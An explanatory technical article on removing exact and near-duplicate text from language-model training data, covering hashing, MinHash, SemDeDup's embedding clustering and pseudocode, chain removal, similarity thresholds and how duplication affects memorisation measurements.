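# Removing Near-Duplicate Training Data with Embeddings: Thresholds, Short Texts and Memorisation

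## What counts as a duplicate, and how machines compare texts

Deduplication is the removal of repeated material from a dataset. It matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because developers train them on huge collections of text, mostly from the web, where repetition is common. News sites run the same agency story, shops paste one product description into thousands of pages, and people copy whole pages. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found that one 61-word English sentence about wedding design appeared 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text.

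Developers remove repeated text to avoid wasting computation and to reduce unwanted memorisation, in which a model can reproduce passages from its training data word for word. A text that closely resembles an earlier one takes as much computation to process as any other but adds little new information. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, suggest that this explains why models learn slowly from uncurated data. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, object to memorisation partly because it may expose somebody's personal data, and partly because frequently repeated text tends to be of poor quality.

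Deduplication is now standard practice. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model theory, describes a shift from matching wording towards matching meaning. SemDeDup (semantic deduplication), the best-known method that works on meaning, turns each example into a list of numbers and deletes examples whose numbers are too close to another's. Whether it deletes the right ones depends on what counts as a duplicate.

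### One advertisement and five variants

Among the pairs that Lee and colleagues found in C4 are two flight advertisements, one for Halifax to Basel and one for Maui to Dubrovnik, with almost the same text around the place names. A shortened version of the first will serve as the original here:

> Book a cheap flight from Halifax to Basel before the end of June.

Five other texts stand in different relations to it:

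- **Exact copy:** the same sentence in capital letters.
- **One word changed:** "Book a budget flight from Halifax to Basel before the end of June."
- **Paraphrase:** "Reserve an inexpensive plane ticket to Basel, leaving Halifax, by 30 June."
- **Same template:** "Book a cheap flight from Maui to Dubrovnik before the end of June."
- **Same topic:** "Fly to Switzerland this summer with our new low fares from eastern Canada."

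The copy in capitals is an exact duplicate, since only the formatting differs. A near-duplicate is a text that differs slightly from another in wording or meaning. The "budget" version is a near-duplicate, and more specifically a fuzzy duplicate, meaning that it shares most of its wording with the original.

Abbas and colleagues sort the data one might want to remove into four classes, roughly by how hard they are to find:

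1. **Perceptual duplicates** look identical to a typical person. Exact duplicates belong here, and so do images with invisible changes to their pixels.
2. **Semantic duplicates** carry largely the same information but look different, such as two crops of one photograph, or two sentences with the same structure and a few synonyms exchanged.
3. **Semantically redundant data** come from different things and still overlap in information. Their example is two photographs of two golden retrievers in two parks.
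4. **Misleading data** do harm, so that a model improves when they go. Mislabelled examples are the obvious case. SemDeDup makes no attempt to find them.

The boundaries between these categories are unclear. The "budget" advertisement passes the synonym test for a semantic duplicate, and the paraphrase presumably belongs with it, but the Maui advertisement is harder to classify. When Abbas and colleagues examined what their method removed from C4, they counted templated text with a changed name or place as semantic duplicates, because nearly all of it repeats. But only the place names identify the destination, so the two advertisements have very little in common if the aim is to teach a model which routes exist.

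Papers also classify shoe advertisements differently. Abbas and colleagues describe a cluster of Nike advertisements as semantically redundant, whereas Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM × DATA*, use two differently worded sports-shoe advertisements as an example of duplicates that a meaning-based method should catch. Some definitions are broader still. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) treats a translation as a semantic duplicate of its source. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) search training data for examples related to test questions. They count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, even if the example poses a more general problem. The shares of "semantic duplicates" reported in two papers may therefore measure quite different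 things.

### Matching the wording: hashes and MinHash

The method that needs the least computation finds only exact duplicates. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and different texts practically never share one, so a program can look for repeated codes instead of comparing texts directly. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, does this with SHA-256, a standard hash function, after normalising the text, which means putting it into a uniform form. If that step converts capitals to lower case, the hash catches the first variant of the advertisement but misses the other four. Even one comma can prevent a match. Lee and colleagues show two copies of a news sentence that differ only by a comma after "1979".

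To catch texts that differ slightly, one can cut each text into short overlapping sequences of words and count how many they share. The original advertisement has 13 words and so 11 three-word sequences, such as "book a cheap", "a cheap flight" and "cheap flight from". The Jaccard index is the number of sequences that both texts contain, divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. Swapping "cheap" for "budget" changes the three sequences that contain the word. The two versions still share eight sequences and each has three of its own, so the index is 8/14, or 0.57.

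| Compared with the original | Same hash after normalising? | Shared sequences | Distinct sequences in all | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | yes | 11 | 11 | 1.00 |
| One word changed | no | 8 | 14 | 0.57 |
| Paraphrase | no | 0 | 21 | 0.00 |
| Same template | no | 6 | 16 | 0.38 |
| Same topic | no | 0 | 22 | 0.00 |

*SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a cleaned collection of Somali web pages, uses three-word sequences and treats pairs at 0.80 or above as duplicates. By that rule only the exact copy counts. The "budget" version falls below the threshold because the text is so short. In a 500-word document, changing one word in the middle would leave 495 shared sequences out of 501, an index of 0.99.

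The position of a changed word also affects the index. If the advertiser had changed "June" to "July", only the final sequence would have differed, and the index would be 10/12, or 0.83. The advert would then pass as a duplicate despite its different deadline, even though the version with a harmless synonym fails. The plain index can't give some words more weight than others, and *Near-Duplicate Text Alignment under Weighted Jaccard Similarity* (2025) likewise criticises it for not distinguishing words like "the" from words that carry content.

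A collection of billions of texts has too many pairs to compute the index for each one, so developers estimate it with MinHash. The idea goes back to work on web search. *Syntactic Clustering of the Web* describes replacing each page's set of sequences, there called shingles, with a "sketch" of a few hundred bytes. In the common version, a hash function assigns each sequence an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. Every distinct sequence across two texts is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two texts' minimums match exactly when the sequence with that number occurs in both. The chance of a match therefore equals the Jaccard index. Repeating this with 64 hash functions, as *SomaliWeb v1* does, gives 64 numbers per text, and the fraction that match estimates the index. For the "budget" pair, about 37 of the 64 should match,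 and the estimate has a standard error of 0.06.

To avoid comparing every list with every other, *SomaliWeb v1* splits the 64 numbers into 16 bands of four and compares two texts only if they agree on every number in at least one band. A pair with index s has a 1 − (1 − s⁴)¹⁶ chance of being compared, which is 0.84 for the "budget" pair. That pair would probably reach the final check, which computes the exact index, and fail it.

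Lee and colleagues instead use sequences of five tokens (words or pieces of words), then confirm each candidate pair by edit similarity, with a cut-off of 0.8. Edit similarity is calculated by dividing the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtracting the result from one. Counted in whole words, the "budget" pair scores 0.92 and the Maui pair 0.85, so this check would accept both as duplicates. But with five-word sequences the index of the "budget" pair drops to 0.5, and at their settings such a pair becomes a candidate only about four times in ten thousand. Two sensible pipelines can therefore miss the same short pair at different stages and for different reasons.

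Large projects still rely mainly on methods of this kind. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model, exact hashing left 12.7 billion documents, MinHash with an exact Jaccard check cut these to 9.8 billion, and a search for repeated passages inside documents brought the total to 9.7 billion. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using exact hashing, then MinHash, then edit distance, and accepting some false positives (pairs wrongly flagged as duplicates) for the sake of speed. *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026) uses MinHash to find and discard formulaic, template-based Wikipedia articles in South Slavic languages.

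MinHash on three-word sequences cannot find the paraphrase, which shares none with the original. Even comparing single words helps only a little. The two texts share four of 21 words, an index of 0.19, and a threshold low enough to accept that pair would also accept the Maui advertisement, which scores 0.73. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this kind of matching on confirmed duplicates of programming problems, using their broad class of semantic duplicates. MinHash at a Jaccard index of 0.8, combined with a search for shared runs of 13 tokens, removed 0.09% of the pairs for one set of problems and 0.00% for the other.

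### Matching the meaning: embeddings and clusters

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model produces for a text. The numbers are the text's coordinates in a space where similar texts lie close together. Real embeddings are long. *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026), which merges differently worded names for the same concept, uses 384 numbers for each name, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

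Suppose a model places the original advertisement at (3, 4), the paraphrase at (4, 3), the same-topic text at (12, 5) and a soup recipe at (−4, 3). Cosine similarity treats each position as an arrow from the origin and measures the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It equals the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. For the original and the paraphrase, that is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25, or 0.96. The same-topic text has length 13 and scores 56/65, or 0.86, against the original. The recipe scores 0. An arrow to (6, 8) would score exactly 1 because it points the same way as the original, and length doesn't affect the score.

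Deciding which texts are duplicates requires choosing a similarity threshold, which Abbas and colleagues write as 1 − ε. With ε at 0.1, the threshold is 0.9, and of these texts only the paraphrase counts as a duplicate of the original. With ε at 0.15, the same-topic text does too. The Maui advertisement's embedding would probably also be close to the original's, since most of the words are the same. Embedding similarity does not replace the overlap count. *FOLD* (2026), a system for fast fuzzy deduplication, treats shared wording and closeness in embedding space as different objectives, and the two kinds of method as complementary.

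Comparing embeddings again involves too many pairs, about 500 billion for a million texts. SemDeDup therefore first groups the embeddings by k-means clustering. K-means starts with k provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points (the centroid), and repeats the last two steps until little changes. If a million texts fall into a thousand equal groups, comparing only within groups leaves about 500 million pairs. However, this method never compares two duplicates that fall into different groups.

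### Memorisation, overfitting and generalisation

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a text is the average penalty for giving low probability to the tokens that came next, so a low loss means good prediction. Developers keep some text out of training and track the loss on it separately.

Generalisation is performance on data that neither appears in the training set nor has a near-duplicate there. It is usually measured by loss on held-out text and scores on unseen test questions. Overfitting is when a model improves on its training data but does no better, or does worse, on new data. It shows as a widening gap between training loss and held-out loss. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that in a small text-generating model, both losses fell at first, then separated when the model began copying its training text.

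Researchers can measure memorisation more precisely with artificial data. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) uses sequences from a known grammar, so the best score possible from complete knowledge of the grammar is also known. If a model beats that score on sequences it saw in training, it must have retained information about those particular sequences.

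Duplicates distort measurements of generalisation when they appear in both the training and evaluation data. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026) reports an extreme case in which nearly 96% of a million test strings for one artificial language were "a" or "aa", both of which were in the training set. A model could score well on that test by remembering two strings. The problem is milder in natural text. Lee and colleagues found that 4.6% of examples in C4's validation set had near-duplicates in its training set, as did 14.35% of those in the validation set of RealNews, a collection of news articles.

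Memorisation is a model's retention of specific training text. It can occur without overfitting, since a model may memorise one phone number while its predictions on new text keep improving. *Learned or Memorized* (2026) cites research suggesting that some memorisation is needed to generalise well. Carlini and colleagues test for memorisation by trying to extract training text. If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", they prompt the model with the first four words and check whether its most likely continuation is the number. In their experiments, the model had to reproduce 50 tokens exactly.

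Some continuations are easy to guess, though. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "The murder was committed by", which a model may well complete with "John Doe" simply because the name is a common placeholder. The cleanest remedy is counterfactual memorisation, which means training models with and without the passage and comparing how well they predict it. This takes a lot of computation. Tiwari and colleagues retrained a small model 50 times for each random seed to test 50 passages.

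A less demanding check is to give the same prompts to a model with different training data. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages without having trained on the collection they came from, while a model of similar size that had trained on it completed 40%. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how often one model reproduces passages from its training data and similar passages from outside it. On ten-token continuations from Wikipedia, the model reproduced the outside passages about a quarter as often as the training passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. The outside passages must also have no near-duplicates in the training data, because a model that has trained on a lightly edited copy has effectively seen the text.

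## How the removal algorithm works, step by step

SemDeDup embeds the examples, scales the embeddings to the same length, clusters them, sorts each cluster, and compares its members with one another. It keeps an example only if its similarity to every earlier example in the sorted cluster is at most 1 − ε. Abbas and colleagues ran most of their tests on LAION-440M, which contains 440 million captioned images from the web, and then applied the same procedure to the text of C4.

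### One embedding per document

For images, the embeddings come from CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. SemDeDup compares only the pictures.

Text is less straightforward because a language model produces an embedding at every token, while the algorithm needs one for the whole document. Abbas and colleagues run each document through OPT-125M, a small open language model, and use the last layer's embedding of the last token. The model processes text from left to right, so only the last token's embedding can reflect the entire document. This embedding may give too much weight to the ending, so two pages about different products could have similar embeddings because both end with the same returns policy. In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues embed web documents the same way before running SemDeDup on them unmodified.

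An alternative is averaging, which Armingaud and Besançon (2025) used in *ManufactuBERT*. Many pages in their collection of web text about manufacturing were too long for their embedding model, so they cut each document into chunks of 512 tokens, embedded the chunks separately and averaged the results. This gives the ending no special weight, but it dilutes differences between documents. Suppose two documents of ten chunks share nine of them. If the chunk embeddings have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another, the two averages have a cosine similarity of 9/10, or 0.90. Armingaud and Besançon use a threshold of 0.85, so they would remove one of the documents, including a chunk that appears nowhere else. Chunks of a real document usually resemble one another, which raises the similarity further.

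Users can also truncate each text before embedding it. NVIDIA's *Semantic Deduplication*, a guide to the version of SemDeDup in its NeMo Curator toolkit, lists an optional limit on how many characters the embedding model receives. Text beyond the limit doesn't affect the comparison, so two different reports with the same standard introduction could be marked as duplicates.

### Clustering and sorting

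Normalising an embedding means dividing it by its length, which gives it length 1. The advertisement at (3, 4) in the earlier example moves to (0.6, 0.8), and its paraphrase moves from (4, 3) to (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is then the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, with no further division.

Abbas and colleagues then use spherical k-means, which also rescales each centroid to length 1 after every round. The average of those two points, (0.7, 0.7), has length 0.99, so the algorithm rescales it to (0.71, 0.71). They chose this variant because it clustered ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, better than ordinary k-means did. They used 50,000 clusters and 100 rounds for LAION-440M, and 11,000 clusters and 20 rounds for C4, by which point the centroids had stopped moving.

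Next, the algorithm sorts each cluster by distance from the centroid, with the farthest item first. The earlier item in a matching pair has priority, so by default SemDeDup favours the less typical of two duplicates. NVIDIA calls this setting "hard" and also offers "easy" and "random". For video, NVIDIA lets users rank clips by their own criteria, such as quality or duration, to keep the best copy.

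### The pseudocode, line by line

The published pseudocode is short. For each cluster, it does the following:

1. Load the embeddings, one per row.
2. Sort the rows by distance to the centroid, in descending order.
3. Multiply this matrix by its own transpose. The entry in row i and column j of the result is the cosine similarity between items i and j.
4. Set every entry on or below the diagonal to zero. The diagonal holds each item's similarity to itself, and the lower half only repeats the upper half. Column j now contains nothing but the similarities between item j and the items before it.
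5. Find the largest value in each column, M.
6. Keep item j if its value of M is at most 1 − ε.

The first column contains only zeros, so the first item always survives and no cluster ends up empty.

Step 3 can need a lot of memory because clusters vary widely in size. The average LAION-440M cluster has 8,748 images, but one holds about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. Its full similarity matrix would have about 10¹¹ entries, or some 400 gigabytes at four bytes each. According to its documentation, NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.stages.deduplication.semantic.pairwise* avoids this by computing the matrix in batches and keeping only one batch in memory. With the default batch size of 1,024, the same cluster needs about 1.3 gigabytes at a time.

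### Chain removal

The maximum in step 5 covers all earlier items, including items that the algorithm itself deletes. Suppose a cluster contains three advertisements:

- **A:** "Book a cheap flight from Halifax to Basel before the end of June."
- **B:** "Book a cheap flight from Halifax to Basel before the end of July."
- **C:** "Book a cheap flight from Halifax to Dublin before the end of July."

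A and B differ in the month, B and C differ in the destination, and A and C differ in both. Assume that A–B and B–C each score 0.96, that A–C scores 0.90, and that the threshold is 0.95. If the sorted order is A, B, C, the matrix after step 4 looks like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest value (M) | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Decision | keep | delete | delete |

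The algorithm deletes B as a duplicate of A, and C as a duplicate of B. Only A remains, and it is not similar enough to C to count as its duplicate. The data therefore no longer contains the Dublin route or any duplicate of it.

A different order can prevent this. If these three advertisements made up the whole cluster, B would be closest to the centroid and come last. The algorithm would keep A and C, which score only 0.90 against each other, and delete only B. Chain removal happens when a chain of matches runs inwards from the edge of the cluster, so that each item comes just after the neighbour that eliminates it. This can occur in a cluster of thousands, where the position of the centroid depends mostly on other items.

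A greedy rule avoids the problem by comparing each item only with the items it has already kept. The similarity between C and A is 0.90, which is below the threshold, so the rule keeps C. Every item it deletes therefore has a surviving duplicate. However, a greedy rule must process items one at a time, while the pseudocode processes a whole cluster with one matrix multiplication and one maximum per column, which suits graphics processors (GPUs) well.

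Connected components is a more aggressive rule. It treats every match as a link, gathers all the items that a path of links joins together, and keeps one item from each group. The three rules compare as follows, if connected components keeps the first item in the sorted order:

| Sorted order | Pseudocode keeps | Greedy rule keeps | Connected components keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | A and C | A |
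| A, C, B | A and C | A and C | A |
| B, A, C | B | B | B |

For any order and threshold, the greedy rule keeps everything that the pseudocode keeps, and the pseudocode keeps everything that connected components keeps. Suppose 1,000 advertisements form a chain in which each counts as a near-duplicate only of the ones next to it. If the sorted order follows the chain, the greedy rule keeps 500 of them and the other two rules keep one.

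Connected components is nonetheless common. *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* applies it to concept names, linking any two with a similarity above 0.85. The method assumes that if A duplicates B and B duplicates C, then A duplicates C, but this is often false for near-duplicates. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for cleaning image data, gives the example of a video in which any two consecutive frames are near-duplicates but the first and last may not be. *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (2022) shows a cat turning into a dog through a series of images, each a near-duplicate of the one before. Its system first forms connected groups, then splits them to correct errors.

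The same thing happens with text. *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (2017) reports four false clusters of 50 to 60 documents each, found in an analysis of about 10,000 pairs of supposed duplicates. A single wrong match can join two large, unrelated groups. *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora* (2026) notes that researchers who match records across databases had already warned about errors spreading this way.

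It is unclear how often chain removal deletes useful text under SemDeDup, because Abbas and colleagues did not compare their pseudocode with a greedy rule. Descriptions of the last step also vary. In their prose, Abbas and colleagues say to keep one item from each "group of semantic duplicates", which could equally describe connected components. Armingaud and Besançon, who wrote their own implementation, describe pruning any document that lies too close to another, which would delete both members of a pair if taken literally. Two projects can therefore report using SemDeDup at the same threshold but keep different documents.

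### How much work clustering saves

Comparing each of n items with every other takes about n² comparisons. If k-means divides the items into k equal clusters, each cluster has n/k items and needs (n/k)² comparisons. Over all k clusters, that makes

k × (n/k)² = n²/k.

For 440 million images, n² is about 1.9 × 10¹⁷. With 50,000 clusters, each has 8,800 images, and the total falls to about 3.9 × 10¹². Abbas and colleagues print 4.6 × 10¹² for the same calculation. The difference hardly matters next to a saving of almost five orders of magnitude. (Counting each pair once, as step 4 of the pseudocode allows, would halve all these numbers.)

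Unequal cluster sizes increase the total number of comparisons, because the number within each cluster grows with the square of its size. LAION-440M has a cluster with about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag and the one with the "Image not found" icons. Together these two need about 2 × 10¹¹ comparisons, which is 5% of the total if all 50,000 clusters were the same size.

Clustering also takes computation. A full pass of k-means compares every item with every centroid, which takes n × k comparisons. For LAION-440M that is 2.2 × 10¹³, more than five times the number of comparisons within clusters. Adding more clusters therefore reduces the comparisons within clusters but increases the comparisons with centroids. The total, nk + n²/k, is smallest when k is the square root of n, which is about 21,000 here.

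Abbas and colleagues report timings that fit this rough calculation. When they increased the number of clusters from 10,000 to 70,000, the clustering time on 8 GPUs rose from about two and a half hours to nine, while the comparison time on 64 GPUs fell from 2 hours 20 minutes to 1 hour 10 minutes. Of the four values they tried, 25,000 clusters used the fewest GPU-hours overall, at 101, and 10,000 clusters used the most, at 164.

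Training CLIP on the full dataset took 11,541 GPU-hours, so deduplication added about 1%. The share is this low partly because training went through the data 32 times. Relative to a single pass, deduplication with 50,000 clusters added 29%. The share would be smaller for a larger model, which takes more compute to train on the same data. The timing breakdown lists only clustering and comparison, so computing 440 million embeddings apparently adds further GPU time, but one deduplicated dataset can be used for many training runs.

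### What clustering misses

Two duplicates that fall into different clusters both survive. To estimate how often this happens, Abbas and colleagues took a random sample of 2,000 clusters and searched for duplicates in each cluster and its 20 nearest neighbours. They then calculated what share of these duplicates SemDeDup finds by searching each cluster alone:

| Share of data kept | 70,000 clusters | 50,000 clusters | 10,000 clusters |
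|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 94.4% | 94.6% | 95.3% |
| 50% | 90.1% | 90.6% | 91.3% |
| 40% | 88.3% | 89.0% | 90.8% |

Using fewer clusters creates fewer boundaries, so the algorithm misses fewer duplicates. It misses more as it removes more data, because a looser threshold matches images that lie farther apart, and these are more likely to fall in different clusters. Keeping 63% of LAION-440M corresponds to a threshold of 0.93, which allows an angle of up to 22 degrees between two matching images. Keeping 40% corresponds to a threshold of 0.835, which allows up to 33 degrees.

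These percentages are probably a little too high. The true number of duplicates is unknown, since finding it would require the comparisons that clustering is meant to avoid. The reference count covers only the 20 nearest clusters, so it misses any duplicates farther away.

Templated text may produce more missed duplicates than photographs do. Tirumala and colleagues found that pages generated from one template form very dense regions of the embedding space, and that k-means wastes clusters on them. If several centroids settle among copies of one template, the copies fall into several clusters, and at least one copy survives in each. Tirumala and colleagues' method, D4, therefore runs SemDeDup first and then clusters the remaining documents again before selecting among them.

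A missed pair does limited damage, because it leaves a redundant example in the data. A false match can delete something unique.

### How much the settings matter

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether the final model depends on the number of clusters, the embedding model or which duplicate is kept. In each test they cut LAION-440M to 40% of its size, trained a new CLIP model on what was left, and measured how often it correctly labelled ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels.

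| What they varied | Version | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters | 70,000 | 67.11% |
| | 50,000 | 66.90% |
| | 10,000 | 66.56% |
| Embedding model | CLIP trained on LAION-440M | 66.90% |
| | OpenAI's CLIP, trained on private data | 66.96% |
| Item to keep | farthest from centroid | 66.90% |
| | random | 66.90% |
| | nearest to centroid | 66.73% |

All the results are within 0.55 percentage points of each other. For comparison, a model trained on a random 40% of the images scored 64.82%. The small advantage of using more clusters may well be noise, because the paper doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, and 10,000 clusters did best on top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's top five guesses.

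The number of clusters also had little effect on which images were kept. When Abbas and colleagues kept 72% of the data, any two of their datasets shared at least 97% of their images, whether they used 10,000 clusters or 70,000. *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024) uses 50,000 clusters for LAION and 30,000 for another image collection, and cites this result as the reason for not tuning either number.

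However, all of these tests were on images, and the results may not carry over to text. Both embedding models were versions of CLIP, so the comparison shows that the embedder's training data made little difference, but it did not test replacing a last-token embedding with an average of chunks. Which item is kept may also matter more for text. If two shops show nearly the same photograph of a shoe, either copy will do, but with the flight advertisements the choice decides which route stays in the data.

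### Searching beyond one cluster

Newer systems also look for duplicates in neighbouring clusters. Many use an inverted-file index, a common tool in vector search. Like SemDeDup, this method divides the collection into clusters, but for each item it searches a fixed number of clusters with the nearest centroids.

That fixed number is wasteful when most items have no duplicates. *SieveIVF* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied four collections of 10 million image embeddings from the training data for Tencent's Hunyuan models. In a collection of everyday scenes, 91% of the sampled images had no match above the threshold. In a collection of tables, only 30% had no match, and a quarter had at least 50.

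SieveIVF stops searching for an item's duplicates after eight clusters in a row have produced no match. If the last match turns up in the third cluster, the search ends after the eleventh, whereas the standard method would continue to the ninetieth. On the Tencent collections, this made the search 4.1 to 7.6 times faster but lost between 0.03 and 1.13 percentage points of the matches that a full search should return. Stopping after two clusters in a row without a match was faster still, but it lost 7 percentage points on the tables.

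Much of that speed-up comes from the standard method's generous limit of 90 clusters. When Hu and colleagues tuned the limit for each collection so that both methods found the same share of matches, SieveIVF was only 1.09 to 1.22 times faster. Its practical advantage is that it works without this tuning, which requires knowing the correct matches in advance.

The same study also indicates what SemDeDup misses by searching one cluster at a time. Hu and colleagues took up to ten of each item's closest matches and counted how many clusters they had to search, starting with the nearest, to find them all. For three of the collections, the nearest cluster was enough for at least half of the items that had matches. For the tables, the median was five clusters, so a search confined to one cluster would have missed at least one match for most of the table images that had any.

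SieveIVF only finds matching pairs. Tencent's pipeline then groups them by connected components, which can recover pairs that the search missed. Hu and colleagues tested this on a sample of matching pairs found by DiskJoin, a system that searches for every pair above a threshold. Only 3.5% to 8.3% of these pairs were direct matches in their own pipeline, which keeps a limited number of neighbours per item, but 95% to 100% ended up in the same group. This shows that grouping rarely separates true matches, but the test didn't measure how often grouping joins items that aren't duplicates, the error that chains of matches produce.

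Methods that look for shared wording have changed in a similar way. *FOLD* searches a graph of neighbouring documents to find fuzzy duplicates quickly in a growing collection.

The threshold that determines which pairs count as duplicates is an input to SieveIVF. The Tencent team set it separately for each collection after examining samples. It chose 0.85 for web pages, 0.90 for science and engineering pages, and 0.93 for tables and scenes, even though all four collections use the same kind of embedding.

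## What the similarity threshold means and why it does not transfer

At a threshold of 0.90, SemDeDup treats two items as duplicates if the angle between their embeddings is less than about 26 degrees. Whether two items at that angle repeat each other depends on the embedding model and the data, so a threshold that works well in one project can remove far too much in another.

### What the ε curves measure

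Abbas and colleagues plotted how the share of LAION-440M images with at least one match grows with ε. At ε = 0.00095, which allows an angle of 2.5 degrees, the share is 30%. At ε = 0.03, or 14 degrees, it is 50%.

These are the shares of images with a match, not the shares deleted. At ε = 0.03, SemDeDup would delete 25% of the dataset if every matched image had exactly one partner, and nearly 50% if the matches formed large groups of copies.

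Such a curve shows how crowded a corpus is in one embedding space. The steep start for LAION-440M is good evidence of real repetition, because two unrelated photographs rarely have nearly identical embeddings. The similarities within clusters also have a large peak at 1. The rest of the curve is harder to interpret because it only counts pairs above a given similarity. A catalogue of 10,000 white mugs, each printed with a different name, could produce much the same curve as 10,000 crops of one photograph.

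Abbas and colleagues also showed the neighbours of a few sample images in order of similarity. The closest were perceptual duplicates, followed by crops and recoloured versions of the same picture. At larger ε, most were different pictures of similar things. These examples make this order plausible, but they do not show what share of the pairs at ε = 0.03 are true duplicates.

C4 has its own curve, on which a given ε corresponds to a different share of the data. Two of its clusters show how the deletions change along the curve. One contained placeholder web pages that differed only in a person's name, and SemDeDup had removed these by the time it had cut the corpus to 90% of its original size. The other was the cluster of Nike advertisements, many of which remained at 90% but few at 20%.

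### Choosing ε to reach a target size

Abbas and colleagues did not choose ε by judging pairs. They decided how much data to keep and then looked for the ε that would achieve it:

1. Cluster the whole dataset.
2. Take a sample of 10% of the clusters.
3. Run the comparison on the sample with two values of ε, which takes a few minutes, and note how much data each one keeps.
4. Draw a straight line between the two results and read off the ε for the target size.

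For example, LAION-440M shrinks to 63% at ε = 0.07 and to 40% at ε = 0.165. A target of 50% is 13 points below the first result, out of a total drop of 23 points. The estimate is therefore

ε = 0.07 + (0.165 − 0.07) × 13/23 = 0.124,

which is a threshold of 0.876.

The two trial values should be fairly close to the target, because the relationship is only roughly linear. At ε = 0, all the data stay because no similarity can exceed the threshold of 1. A straight line from that point to ε = 0.165 gives 0.102 for a target of 63%, but the correct value is 0.07 because the curve is steep near ε = 0.

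Sampling whole clusters also matters. Suppose a million documents form 500,000 pairs of copies, so deduplication should remove half of them. In a random sample of 10% of the documents, each document has only about a 10% chance of having its copy in the sample too, so SemDeDup would remove about 5% of the sample. A sample of whole clusters keeps most pairs together, so the fraction removed is roughly right.

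The number of clusters hardly affects the choice of threshold. Even at ε = 0.26, changing the number of clusters altered the size of the resulting dataset by only 2%.

This procedure chooses ε to keep a set share of the documents, so it gives an ε for any corpus, even one without duplicates. Suppose two corpora each contain a million documents, with 400,000 surplus copies in the first and 50,000 in the second. Keeping 63% means deleting 370,000 documents from each. Even if SemDeDup always deleted surplus copies first, it would leave 30,000 of them in the first corpus and delete 320,000 documents that were not copies from the second.

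The alternative is to choose the lowest threshold at which nearly all flagged pairs are true duplicates. Someone then has to judge whether sample pairs are duplicates, and the final size of the dataset is not set in advance. A budget rule makes sense when computing time is the constraint, and developers can check it by retraining a model on the remaining data. It is a poor choice for a collection of flight advertisements if every route needs to stay.

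The later paper *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* also set its thresholds by hand to reach a target size. It kept 63% of LAION-440M and 80% of DataComp Medium, another collection of captioned images, because earlier results on LAION had favoured keeping 60% to 80%. It therefore reused a range of sizes rather than a value of ε. This avoids the problem of differing similarity scales, but it still assumes that the two collections are about equally repetitive. That is doubtful because LAION-440M had already gone through several filters, while DataComp Medium was unfiltered.

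A single ε also affects some parts of a corpus much more than others. In a sample of 2,000 LAION clusters, large values of ε removed most of the images in the biggest clusters. A target of 63% for the whole dataset may therefore leave very few images of a common subject.

### Embedding models use different scales

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but many embedding models use only part of that range. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose model A gives every text an embedding of length 1. Model B produces the same embeddings but adds an identical component of length 2 to each, at right angles to everything else. If a pair has similarity s under model A, its similarity under model B is

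(s + 4) / 5.

| Similarity under model A | Similarity under model B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 |

Both models rank all pairs in the same order, so neither is better at finding duplicates. But a threshold of 0.90 for model B flags every pair that scores above 0.50 under model A. Real embeddings also tend to favour some directions. Joshua Kazdan and colleagues note in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that even EmbeddingGemma-300m, a recent, widely used model, does not spread texts evenly.

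Different representations can also rank pairs differently. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared school maths problems with several kinds of rewritten version. Versions that mostly swapped names and numbers tended to have higher similarity scores than paraphrases when the problems were represented by word counts, but paraphrases scored highest with sentence embeddings from a small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

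Their pipeline discards a new version of a problem if its cosine similarity to an existing one, calculated from word counts, exceeds 0.85. By that measure, the flight advertisement from Halifax to Basel scores 0.92 against the version with "budget" in place of "cheap", just under 0.85 against the Maui version, and 0.32 against the paraphrase. The rule would discard only the "budget" version. The same threshold would give quite different results in a system that uses embeddings.

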